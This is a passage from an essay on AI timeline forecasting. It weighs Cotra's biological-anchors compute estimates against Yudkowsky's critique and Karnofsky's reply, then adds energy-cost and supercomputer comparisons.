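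However, this comparison counts better methods as if they were just more computing. Nobody has trained a 2020 design with two million times GPT-3's compute, so nobody knows whether it could prove such theorems. Some later additions, such as reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, may have provided abilities that the older method would not have reached at any affordable size.

This is close to the objection Yudkowsky raised against Cotra in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also recalled Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that ten trillion operations per second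 would match the brain and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it well before then, but nobody knew how to turn them into anything like a human mind.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he used Cotra's estimates as a loose upper limit on when AI would arrive, not to find the exact date. He argued that AI will arrive sooner if new ideas let it be built with less computing than Cotra assumed, and that anyone who expects it to take far longer has to explain why so much computing wouldn't be enough.

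The rapid improvement in algorithms since 2020 fits both men's positions. Yudkowsky was right that ideas would change the amount of computing needed by more than Cotra allowed, and Karnofsky was right that this error would probably make her dates too late. But his upper limit assumes that enough computing can make up for ideas that are never found, which isn't realistic at the top of Cotra's range. Recent AI chips manage about a trillion FLOP per joule. At that rate, 10⁴¹ FLOP would use more energy than the world now consumes in 100 million years, so nobody could repeat evolution's search without first finding a way to do it with far less energy.

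The limit can shift from missing ideas to computing power. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos became the first to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed it could have done the arithmetic to train the first GPT model, from 2018, in about five hours, but nobody had thought of the design yet. The GPT-6 Astra run would have taken Roadrunner about 30,000 years, so researchers in 2008 could not have completed it even with full instructions.
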